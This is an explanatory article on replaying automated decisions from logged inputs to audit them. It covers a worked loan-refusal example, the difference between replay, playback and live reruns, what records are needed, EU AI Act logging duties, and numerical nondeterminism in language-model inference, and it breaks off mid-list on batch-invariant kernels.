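# Replaying automated decisions: what re-running a procedure on logged inputs can and cannot audit

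## What it means to replay a decision

Computer programs now make, or help make, many decisions that clerks and officials used to make alone, such as whether a bank lends, which tax returns an authority examines and who gets a visa. When an applicant disputes such a decision, or a regulator wants to check a batch of them, one option is a replay, which means running the same program again on the data the organisation logged at the time and checking whether it produces the same result. In principle, this works for a fixed rule, a statistical score, a language model or an AI agent (a program in which a language model picks and carries out a series of actions, such as database lookups and payments).

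Agents need some such check because they act in long chains that can be hard to piece together afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability among its principles for agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Replay is one way to do that, but it establishes less than "reconstruct and verify" suggests, partly because of how replay is defined.

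### The definition

Written as a function, a decision is

*y* = *f*(*x*, *v*, *s*, *e*)

where *f* stands for running the decision procedure (the program, rule or model that turns inputs into a decision) and

- *y* is the output, such as "approve" or "refuse";
- *x* is the set of recorded inputs;
- *v* is the version of the procedure, including its settings and reference tables;
- *s* is the seed, the number that starts a random number generator and so fixes every "random" choice that follows;
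- *e* is the computing environment, meaning the hardware, the operating system and the other software on the machine.

The environment is the easiest of these to forget. Some programs change their behaviour with the time of day, the files on the machine or the configuration of its hardware, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law-review article on holding automated decisions to legal standards.

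The record is whatever the organisation kept about the decision: inputs, version, settings, seed, time and output. A replay takes *x*, *v* and *s* from the record and computes a new output, *y*′ = *f*(*x*, *v*, *s*, *e*′), where *e*′ is usually the auditor's machine rather than the original one. The result is a match if *y*′ agrees with the recorded *y* under a stated rule of comparison, and a mismatch otherwise. Replay is simplest when the procedure is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs, version and settings always give the same output. Spreadsheet formulas are normally deterministic, but language models often are not.

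### A loan refusal

Take an invented case. A person with an income of 4,000 dollars a month applies for a loan. The credit file shows debts that cost 1,500 a month. The lender's rule is to refuse when debts exceed 36% of income. Here the ratio is 1,500 / 4,000 = 37.5%, so the program returns a refusal, and the lender keeps this record:

| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Time of decision | 3 March 2026, 10:14 |
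| Monthly income (*x*) | 4,000 |
| Monthly debts on the credit file (*x*) | 1,500 |
| Procedure version (*v*) | Debt rule, version 2.3 |
| Setting (*v*) | Refuse if debts exceed 36% of income |
| Seed (*s*) | None; the rule makes no random choices |
| Output (*y*) | Refuse: debts too high in relation to income |

The table doesn't list the environment, but this hardly matters for a rule this simple, since any working computer gets the same result when it divides 1,500 by 4,000. An auditor loads version 2.3, enters the two amounts, and gets 37.5% and a refusal, which matches the original result.

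Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025), part of the US company's guide for lenders who sell it mortgages, sets real caps of this kind. The maximum is 36% for loans that a person assesses by hand, or 45% if the borrower meets certain credit-score and reserve requirements, and 50% for loans that go through the company's automated system. The guide also counts the payment on the new mortgage, which the invented rule leaves out. An applicant at 37.5% is over one of these limits and under the other two. The same inputs therefore give different answers depending on the version and settings, so a replay tests a specific procedure only if it fixes both.

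The auditor's replay shows only that version 2.3 returns a refusal when given an income of 4,000 and debts of 1,500. That would be true even if nobody at the lender had run version 2.3 on 3 March. To conclude that the lender refused this person by applying version 2.3, the auditor has to rely on the record.

Even with a trustworthy record, one match on a yes-or-no outcome is weak evidence. Any cap below 37.5% would produce the same refusal, and a loan officer could have refused the applicant for unrelated reasons. If the lender had been using an undisclosed cap of 33%, the replay of this case would still match. The discrepancy would appear only for applicants with ratios above 33% and up to 36%, whom the lender refused but version 2.3 approves. A mismatch is much more informative. If the procedure is deterministic and the auditor has set up the re-run correctly, a single mismatch shows that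 something in the record is wrong or missing, or that the lender did something other than what it described.

### Other checks that go by the same name

Several operations that people call replay don't re-run the decision procedure on the original inputs. The simplest is an integrity check, which tests whether anyone has altered the log. In a common design, each entry is stored with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous hash. If someone later changed the applicant's debts from 1,500 to 1,400, the entry would no longer fit the chain of hashes. But the check doesn't recalculate the ratio of debts to income. If the lender had refused a person with debts of 1,000, against its own rule, and had logged the refusal accurately, the log would pass.

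*On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) reports a "replay verification" of nearly this sort. The procedure reloads an engine's stored raw output and the policy that turns this output into a decision, then recomputes three identifiers, all of which matched the stored ones. This is a fair check on the last step, from raw output to decision, but it does not re-run the engine. For this reason, Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a study of programs that learn by trial and error, treats hash-chain checks and re-execution as separate mechanisms that cannot replace each other.

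Playback runs code but gives it stored results at its boundaries, the points where a procedure receives something from outside itself, such as a database answer, a clock reading or a model's reply. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system for agents that stores every reply from a language model under a hash of the full request. On replay, the system serves the stored reply instead of calling the model again. Nakajima says explicitly that this repeatability applies to re-reading an existing log, not to running the agent again.

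Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, tested how much playback can miss. They took six recorded incidents, including a refund of the wrong size and the deletion of a production file, and added a guard against the mistake to the software tool at fault in each. Then they planted 192 small faults in the code of the guarded tools. A test that used the recorded response at every boundary caught none of them, because the tools never ran. A test that ran the tools on their recorded arguments caught 51. Of the remaining 141, no test built from those recordings could have caught 110, and the other 31 changed only details that the test ignored on purpose. The benchmark is small and its models are simulated, so running the tools may catch a different share of faults in other systems. A test that only returns stored responses will still catch no faults in the tools' code, because changing the code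 doesn't change those responses.

A replay takes *x* from the record and computes *y*, whereas playback takes *y*, or an intermediate result the procedure was supposed to compute, from the record. In the loan case, running the rule on the stored credit file is a replay, and returning the stored word "refuse" is playback. If the procedure includes a language model, whether using the model's stored reply counts as a replay depends on what the auditor is auditing. When the model's judgement is the decision, using the stored reply tests only the code around it. *AgentTriage* (2026) uses the word differently. It calls a security diagnosis "replayable" when a third party can recompute it from recorded events without running a language model, which repeats the analyst's work but not the agent's.

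A live rerun has the opposite problem, since it runs the procedure but fetches fresh data. Suppose the applicant has since paid off a loan that cost 200 a month. The lender's system requests the credit file again, finds debts of 1,300, calculates 32.5% and approves. This approval is not evidence against the refusal in March, which followed from the file as it stood then. A second refusal would also prove little, because the new file might contain different debts that also exceed the cap. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, makes the same distinction for agents. When an agent calls its tools again, a different result can come from the agent or from the tools' new outputs, and only freezing those outputs separates the two causes. *Proof of Execution* (2026), on verifying agents' actions, describes a faithful replay as showing internal consistency under the recorded context,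 without implying that the world is unchanged.

### What an auditor may want to conclude

With a match in hand, an auditor may be tempted to conclude any of the following:

1. The lender used the procedure it says it used.
2. The record is genuine: the inputs, version and output are those of the day, and nobody has invented or changed them.
3. The record is complete: it contains every decision, and every step that mattered.
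4. The inputs were true.
5. The rule was lawful and sound.
6. The reason the lender gave was the one that decided the case.

A match is direct evidence only of whether the lender used the stated procedure, and only if the record is genuine. If a lender refused people on a whim and then wrote into each record whatever debts would have justified the refusal, every replay would match. Liu says that re-executing what a log contains verifies the log but cannot establish that whoever kept it was honest. Kroll and colleagues similarly say that audit logs alone give an outsider no guarantee that they reflect what the system did.

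Replay cannot show that a record is complete, because nobody can replay a decision that is not in the record. A recorded decision may also be missing some of its steps. In a follow-up study, *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran two small models three times each on eight bookkeeping tasks and logged their calls to software tools. The logs agreed perfectly across repeats, and they still did after Khatchadourian deleted the first call, or all the calls, from every log. If the same faulty logger records both the original run and the replay, both logs will be missing the same calls.

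A replay does not check whether the inputs were true, because it starts from whatever the credit file contained, including any mistakes. Nor does it test the merits of the rule. Engineers can sometimes use a much stronger technique, proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a replay covers only one. Kroll and colleagues note that even such a proof does not show whether the specification is lawful, socially acceptable or good policy.

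In the loan case, the stated reason is part of the output, so the replay reproduces it. This shows only that the program attaches that reason to this case. Suppose the program also refuses anyone who has held a job for less than a year, and the applicant started six months ago. The debts may then have made no difference. In the United States, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule about credit refusals, requires that the stated reasons accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". Where a lender combines a score with a person's judgement, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed.

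The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled similarly on 27 February 2025 in a dispute over an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. It held that whoever controls the data must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* also entitles the person assessed to an explanation in an "intelligible and easily accessible form". Both texts include the word "actually", so a lender cannot satisfy either with a clear account of a rule it did not use.

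### Procedural regularity

These demands presuppose what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that an organisation makes its decisions under a set of rules announced in advance and applies them consistently in each case. They connect it with the American constitutional principle of due process, under which rules must be general and not made to fit one individual, and they break it down into four requirements. The organisation must use the same rule for every decision. It must choose the rule, and reliably record that choice, before it knows whom the decisions will concern. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision. No interested party may control any random choice that the procedure needs.

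Replay tests reproducibility directly. If the auditor runs one version of the program over many cases, replay also gives some evidence of whether the lender applied the same rule to all of them. It cannot show that the lender fixed the rule beforehand, because a program written after the decisions could also reproduce them. A match on the recorded seed also does not rule out that someone tried many seeds and kept the one that gave the result they wanted.

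Regularity comes before the question of whether the rule is any good because, as Kroll and colleagues argue in a footnote, it is "fruitless" to verify an algorithm's properties if nobody can determine that the algorithm made the decision. A regulator might show, for example, that the lender's debt rule takes no account of gender. That finding applies to the people the lender refused only if the rule produced the refusals. If the lender's staff overrode the program, or a different version was running, the finding may be correct and still have no bearing on anyone's loan.

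This happens without any intent to deceive. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), researchers audited their own system, a filter against malicious instructions hidden in text that reaches an AI agent. Their published rule was to deny any request whose risk score reached a threshold. In the logged decisions, they found that every denial under this rule fell within the first 48 requests, and that the same request could get different outcomes early and late in the sequence. A component in the decision path carried information from one request to the next. This was an input that nobody had listed in *x*. The researchers could see the problem only because they had recorded each decision's position in the sequence and their test set happened to contain repeats. The published rule was not the one in force, so a review of whether its threshold was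 too strict would have examined the wrong rule.

"Fruitless" is too strong if it covers every kind of audit. Kroll and colleagues themselves cite a 1991 study in which testers bargained for cars with the same strategy, and dealers gave women and members of minorities worse prices than white men. The dealers had announced no rule to check, but the study could still find a pattern in the outcomes. The argument does hold for claims about a rule, such as that it ignores gender, that its cap is 36%, or that it treats two equal applicants equally. An outcome study can show that a lender refuses one group more often, but an auditor has to know which program ran to identify the threshold or line of code responsible.

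## What has to be recorded for a replay to be possible

The record of the invented loan refusal contains only income and debts, which is enough because the rule does one division and uses nothing else. Most procedures also use information the applicant didn't submit, some of which nobody thinks of as an input. For example, the software filter's outcomes depended on a request's place in the sequence.

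*Proof of Execution* sorts the things a procedure depends on into three classes. Some are deterministic, such as a division, and an auditor can run them again. Others, such as a credit file, change over time, but the organisation can save a copy and use it in the replay. The third class is anything that varies and that nobody captured, which a replay cannot reproduce. An organisation therefore has to choose what to save before it makes a decision, because many of these inputs will have changed or disappeared by the time someone disputes that decision.

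### What a procedure may draw on

The examples in this table come from a more elaborate version of the lender's program.

| Input | Example | What fails if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted data | The income on the application form | The replay cannot start |
| Database and web responses | The credit file | The auditor has to fetch the file again, which makes the check a live rerun |
| Retrieved documents | A page of lending policy that a language model looks up | The same link may now lead to a newer text |
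| Clock time | The age of an unpaid debt | The program uses today's date, and an old debt may no longer count |
| Reference tables | Exchange rates for income in another currency | The program converts the income at today's rate |
| Thresholds | The cap of 36% | The auditor can recompute the ratio but not the decision |
| Earlier decisions held in memory | A limit on the total lent per day | The program starts from zero and approves a loan that exceeded the limit |
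| Order of arrival | Two applicants competing for the last loan under that limit | The replay may approve the wrong one |
| Other people's records | A score that ranks applicants against each other | Nobody can compute a rank from a single file |

If the income is missing, the replay stops and the auditor knows why. A missing exchange rate is worse, because the program will probably use a different one. Suppose the applicant earned 3,700 euros a month and the rate in March was 1.10 dollars. The income was then 4,070 dollars, the debts of 1,500 dollars came to 36.9% of it, and the program refused the application. At a later rate of 1.14, the same income is 4,218 dollars, the ratio falls to 35.6%, and the replay approves the application. The auditor sees a mismatch and may suspect the lender of ignoring its own rule.

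Clock readings cause similar trouble, since a programmer can add one anywhere in the code. Nakajima's system for agents forbids its components to read the clock, draw random numbers or create their own identifiers. They must take the time from the logged event that triggered them and get identifiers from a generator that produces the same ones on replay. Nothing stops a component from breaking these rules during the original run. If it reads the clock, it works normally, and the violation is detected only when a strict replay produces an event that differs from the logged one.

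A saved response does not show where its contents came from. The credit file may include a score that a credit bureau calculated from data the lender never held. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018), a paper on tracing data through connected systems, points out that organisations usually lose track of data once it passes between software components or companies. The lender's record can be used to replay the lender's program with the bureau's score taken as given, but checking the score would also require a record kept by the bureau.

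### A log without the deciding numbers

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* audits a filter whose log was detailed but lacked information needed for a replay. In 13 of the test set's 1,120 groups of identical texts, an early request and a later one got different outcomes despite having the same logged scores.

The researchers found the cause by reading the code. For each request, the filter took its thresholds from a calibration component, which supplied different values until it had observed a minimum number of requests (50 by default). The log did not include those thresholds, so to replay an early request, an auditor would need either the thresholds in force at the time or every earlier request, in order.

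The log also lacked the combined score that the filter compared with the thresholds. It did contain signals that went into that score, such as the output of the filter's rules and a score for the meaning of the text. For 1,552 requests, the logged reason for the outcome was that the score was below 0.36, the threshold for human review. In 1,030 of these, the logged score for meaning was 0.36 or higher. This is not a contradiction, because the filter compared the combined score with the threshold, but nobody can check these decisions against the logged score for meaning.

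The researchers had to infer even the figure of 0.36. The released code contained four candidates for the review threshold, ranging from 0.36 to 0.49. The researchers knew that one adjustment in the program capped certain scores at 0.05 below the threshold and another raised certain scores to 0.02 below it. They found 158 records at exactly 0.31 and 88 at exactly 0.34, and both clusters imply a threshold of 0.36. The threshold for outright denial produced no such clusters, so they could not tell from the records what it was after the first phase. Logging both thresholds and the combined score with every request would have made this inference unnecessary.

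### Scores that depend on other people

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district in Texas rated its teachers partly by a statistical score from the software company SAS. The score compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the statewide average. The district made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts, and the teachers' union sued.

In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas defined a score as accurate if it followed from the vendor's own algorithms, the right data and properly working software. This is almost the sense of accuracy that a replay tests, and it is separate from whether the score measured good teaching. The teachers could not check accuracy even in this narrow sense. The vendor, SAS, kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district. The district admitted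 that it did not verify the scores and that teachers who tried to replicate their own would fail. The teachers' expert also failed, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had.

Even if the code had been published, a teacher could not have verified her score without the data behind all the scores. Because the score measured each teacher against others, the inputs for one teacher included the test results of students all over the state. The district had told teachers that to recalculate one score, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. The court concluded that "the accuracy of one score hinges upon the accuracy of all".

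The Houston court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. Their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested, and an appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute. The Houston court took the same view of the district's general explanations of the scoring system, and refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that they had no meaningful way to contest their scores. It rejected their other claims, including the claim that using the scores was irrational. The court said a public employer must drop the policy if it cannot use a secret algorithm and still give its staff due process, but it did not require the trade secrets to be disclosed.

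The parties settled before a final judgment. According to the union's press release, which Ravitch (2017) reprinted in *good news vam is dead in houston*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them. A lender that ranks applicants against each other has the same difficulty as Houston. To make one refusal replayable, it must keep a copy of every applicant's data as they stood on the day of the refusal.

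### Capturing inputs at the boundary

A lender can list the inputs of a debt rule by hand. An agent may make dozens of calls in an order that nobody fixed beforehand, so developers usually record whatever passes through its boundaries. In Chronicle, the tool by Chawla and Koul, this works as follows:

1. A developer adds one line of code to mark each boundary. Besides calls to models and tools, these include the points where the agent chooses its next step.
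2. Every time the running program crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version and its settings. It removes passwords and other secrets first.
3. Chronicle numbers the crossings by name, so the third call to a model named "agent" becomes agent[3].
4. For a replay, the tester chooses which crossings run live, with new code if desired. Chronicle serves the others from the record.
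5. A test then checks what the agent did, for example whether a tool refused a dangerous order.

In one of the six recorded incidents, the request was to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the order tool treated the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. In the replay, Chronicle returns the model's first reply from the record and runs the order tool live on the recorded arguments. The test fails with the original tool and passes with one that blocks orders of that size.

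In all six incidents, Chronicle's tests correctly failed the faulty tools and passed the repaired tools and harmless rewrites. When every crossing was served from the record, 20 repetitions produced identical runs without calling a model. Recording took 23 microseconds per crossing and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage, so the overhead is negligible for agents like these. But Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so the results show that the mechanism works but provide little evidence about long production runs with loops and retries.

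Chawla and Koul also make an exception for boundaries that read hidden state, such as a clock or a database. Chronicle stores a boundary's inputs and outputs, but nothing that happens in between. Suppose the lender marks a function that takes an applicant's name, looks up the debts in a database and returns "refuse", so that the record contains only the name and the refusal. If the auditor serves the function from the record, it returns the refusal without calculating anything, and if the auditor runs it live, it reads today's database. The lender would have to mark the database query itself to get the debts into the record. Chronicle cannot warn about boundaries that nobody marked, so a forgotten call runs live during the replay.

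*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that avoids the need for marking by recording network traffic. Agrepl places a proxy (a relay that all traffic passes through) between the agent and the outside world, and stores every request and response. During a replay, it runs the agent's program again with the network cut off and answers its requests from the stored traffic. In 250 replays across five kinds of task, agrepl reproduced every run faithfully, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%. According to the project page, Taiwrash's *agrepl*, the tool works for programs in any language and needs no changes to their code. The page describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", which is true of the models and outside services, for which agrepl does playback in the sense defined earlier. The agent's own code does run again.

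A proxy captures web requests that a developer might forget to mark, but it misses clock readings, local files and values in memory because they never cross the network. In the loan case, it would store the credit file as it arrived from the bureau but miss the 36% cap in the lender's settings file. Chronicle can capture both if someone marks the right places. An auditor who wants a full record of an agent probably needs both the captured traffic and a saved copy of the program, its settings and its tables.

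### When the code makes a request that is not in the record

Stored responses are useful only if the program makes the same requests as before. The requests may differ if the auditor runs a newer version, or if a missing input causes the original version to take a different branch.

A replay tool that returns stored responses in a fixed order may return the wrong one if the agent changes the order of its requests. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which sets out a method for testing companies' AI agents, describes this problem. If the old agent looked up the submission before the policy and the changed agent looks up the policy first, the changed agent receives the submission instead. The test fails although the change was harmless. The paper recommends choosing each response by the content of the request and the simulated state of the session, regardless of order.

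Chronicle has a milder form of this weakness. It raises an error if the program crosses a boundary more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect when two calls to the same function have swapped places. If the new code looks up the co-signer before the applicant, each lookup returns the other person's file. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), on finding faults in groups of cooperating agents, uses a stricter test. Its system returns a stored result only if both the content of the call and its position in the run match the record.

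Developers also have to decide what happens when nothing in the log matches a request. Nakajima's system has a permissive mode, which sends the request live and saves the reply in a new log, and a strict mode, which stops with an error at the first event that differs from the record. The permissive mode helps a developer see what an edited instruction does. In an audit, it would turn part of the replay into a live rerun, so an auditor should insist on the strict mode. Agrepl cannot send live requests during a replay, but its roadmap includes "fuzzy" matching, which carries a similar risk because the program could receive the answer to a slightly different request.

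No form of matching can supply data that nobody collected. Suppose version 2.4 of the lender's rule also uses how long the applicant has held a job, calculated from the start date. The March record lacks that date because the lender did not collect it under version 2.3. The auditor can still replay version 2.3, but can run version 2.4 only up to the point where it needs the date.

### Records that are complete but hard to use

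A replay can also fail even when every file has been stored. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Before Profitable* using QuantHarness, a system in which language models write and test strategies for trading shares. A language model acting as auditor had to find the relevant evidence in each of 44 records of the system's work, including the files needed for a replay. A separate program then repeated the checks on the approved strategy, including a trial on past market data, and worked out whether the system had been right to adopt the final version.

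| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Successful replays |
|---|---|---|
| All files, with descriptive names, links and an index | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, numbered, without links or index | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Only the final strategy and summaries | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that saving files is not enough without organisation. The second row probably makes organisation look more important than it is, because the auditor could make only twelve calls per record and had to find at least twelve items, plus the other files for the replay. The index let it look up many items in one call instead of searching for them. An auditor allowed more calls might have found the rest without the index, because nothing was missing. In the third row, more calls would not have helped, because the intermediate files were missing.

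A successful replay here also leaves out part of the process. One of the models reviews each strategy before the system adopts it, and the replay uses the recorded review instead of repeating it. The practical advice still applies to the lender. If it keeps decisions in one system and credit files in another, each decision needs an identifier that leads to the exact file, table and settings used to make it.

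### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some logging by "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act probably would not cover the invented debt rule, because it defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and this rule only compares a ratio with a fixed cap.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. Under Articles 19 and 26, as summarised in *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, providers must keep the logs that are under their control, and organisations that use the systems must keep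 theirs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems classed as high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

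Logs that satisfy Article 12 may not be enough for a replay. The article refers to "events" and does not require the full inputs, the program version, the thresholds or the state of the memory. A log entry with a time, a score and a refusal could serve all three purposes without letting an auditor re-run the decision. The Act is more specific only about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Even for those systems, it requires only the input data for which a search led to a match, so nobody could replay a search that wrongly found no one. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a dispute that reaches a court.

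*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that common logs fall short of Article 12 when people and AI systems share the work. Such logs typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but don't show who delegated what to whom or whether anyone exercised oversight. They are a good start for replaying the automated part, but they still lack thresholds, reference tables and any data the program retained from earlier cases.

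A technical standard could fill the gap, but the one on logging is not finished everywhere. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, the last stage before publication. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already gives it the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. The standard's stated scope is logging events in AI systems and does not mention re-execution. VDE, a German engineering association, reports that a separate European draft, EN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to become the official route to complying with the Act's logging rules.

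European data protection law limits what an organisation can keep for a replay. Under its principle of data minimisation, an organisation may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and people can in some cases have their data erased. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, warn that recording everything indiscriminately raises concerns about privacy and surveillance, but also note that incomplete records can misdirect blame. Deleting or masking a value leaves a replay unaffected only if the procedure never used that value. The conflict between replay and data protection is sharper for jointly computed scores, because one person's right to check a result depends on the organisation keeping everyone else's data.

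## Why the same inputs can give a different result

A replay can disagree with the record even if the lender saved every input and the auditor runs the right version. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) separates two explanations. A program is non-deterministic if it gives different results on the same machine under the same conditions. It is non-invariant if its result repeats under the same conditions but changes with something that should not matter, such as the type of processor or the number of other requests on the server. An outsider cannot tell these apart, because either way the same inputs produce different outputs. Logging the extra condition makes a non-invariant program replayable, but developers have to rewrite a non-deterministic one.

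### Rounding and the order of addition

Much of the variation starts with the way computers store fractions. The usual format, double precision, keeps 53 binary digits of each number. Binary digits cannot express 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, just as decimal digits cannot express one third, so the computer stores the nearest value available and rounds again after each addition. As a result, the order of addition matters:

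(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and the excess remains after the computer adds 0.3. In the second, 0.2 + 0.3 comes out as exactly 0.5, and adding 0.1 gives the same stored value as typing 0.6. No other double-precision number lies between the two results.

Suppose the lender replaces its debt rule with a risk score. An applicant gets 0.1 for a short credit history, 0.2 for an irregular income and 0.3 for a missed payment, and the program refuses anyone whose total is above 0.6. If it adds the items in that order using floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the total slightly more than 0.6, and it refuses the applicant. If the database returns the items in reverse order, the total is 0.6 and the program approves. An auditor could therefore run the right version on the right inputs and still get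 a different decision from the original. Sorting the items before adding them would make the result repeatable. Using whole numbers of tenths would be better, because 1 + 2 + 3 is 6 in any order.

The problem is hard to avoid in language models because they add up thousands of fractions to get a single intermediate value, often with far fewer digits than double precision. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the loss of precision with a format that keeps three significant digits, in which 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The article also reports that shuffling eight numbers 10,000 times and adding them up in double precision produced 102 different sums, although their exact sum is zero.

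A program that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors each time, so rounding alone does not make its results unpredictable. When a replay differs, an auditor therefore has to find what changed the order of addition or the numbers.

### Random draws, thread timing and changed machines

The simplest cause is an unrecorded random draw. A lender might send one in twenty applications, picked at random, to a loan officer. The draw repeats if the auditor has the seed, the same random number generator and the number of draws the program had already made. Giving each decision its own recorded seed removes the need to count earlier draws. (Whether someone chose the seed to get a particular result is a separate question.)

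Thread timing is harder to deal with. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among many cores. In an atomic addition, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which core finishes first. Cankaya explains that the order varies with delays in reading memory, clock frequency and even chip temperature. Nobody can realistically log all of these. Instead, each core can keep its own partial sum, and the program can combine the partial sums in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this change for part of training, where atomic additions had made runs unrepeatable.

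Updating a software library can also change the order of addition, even if the model stays the same. When Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs, the internal values of one model differed by 1–5%. Between versions 12.8 and 12.9, nothing changed on the GPU tested, an A100. An auditor therefore can't assume that a small update will or won't change the result, and the safe course is to save the original software. Developers usually do this with a container, a packaged copy of a program and its libraries, and record a hash of the package.

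The hardware matters because different generations of GPU add and round differently. In Cankaya's tests, two kinds of A100 gave identical results, and so did two kinds of H100 and the closely related H200, but results differed between the A100 and the H100. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between generations in *EigenAI*, which describes a commercial service built around exact repetition. They processed 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines, and all the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. None matched between an A100 and an H100. This 0% match rate overstates the difference, because each hash covered the model's numerical scores as well as its text. The scores differed by only about 0.0000001, so much of the text may have been the same. Alves and colleagues also traced some variation to faulty memory, which they fixed by turning on error correction.

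### Why temperature zero and a fixed seed are not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first calculates a score for every token it could write next, and then a sampling step picks one. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a method for checking a provider's outputs, describe how most modern serving software does this. Leaving out some optional filters, the chosen token is

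*t* = the *i* that maximises (*ℓᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*)

where *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is a random number that depends on the seed. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random term, and fixing the seed makes it repeat. Neither setting controls the scores *ℓᵢ*. If "approve" and "refuse" have almost equal totals, a rounding difference in the scores can swap them.

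Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Once answers differ, the model continues from different texts, so they diverge further. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect is especially strong in models that reason at length before answering, where a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought and sometimes a different conclusion.

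Many people had blamed thread timing for this. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation, because the calculations that produce a model's scores normally contain no atomic additions, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same bits every time. The main cause is the batch size, meaning the number of requests that the server processes together. It affects the result as follows:

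1. Requests from different users arrive at the server, which groups them into a batch to save time.
2. If the batch is large, there are enough separate sums to give every core its own. A core adds four numbers as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*.
3. If the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several of them. Two cores add the same numbers as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*).
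4. The two orders round differently, and the scores change slightly.

If the server received the same set of requests again, grouped in the same way, it would return the same answers. But a user controls only one of those requests. The load on the server is an input missing from the first section's *x*, like the position in the sequence that affected the software filter's decisions. If the lender used a language model to assess applications, the same application could get a different answer at a busy hour than at night.

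In mixture-of-experts models, other people's requests can affect the result in a second way. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues note that if an expert has limited capacity, other requests can affect which expert handles a given token. A token sent to a different expert goes through a different calculation, so the difference is more than rounding.

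A shared seed still helps a great deal. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched between provider and verifier. The verifier computed each token from the provider's preceding text, so one mismatch couldn't affect later tokens. If a model instead continued from its own text, and each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, it would reproduce a 100-token answer in full only about 13% of the time.

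### Batch-invariant kernels

One solution is to make the order of addition independent of the batch size. This means changing the kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three operations in a model that involve long sums:

- Normalisation, which rescales the model's internal values. The new kernel keeps each sum on one core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.
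- Matrix multiplication. The new kernel uses one way of dividing up the work for every batch size, instead of the fastest way for each.
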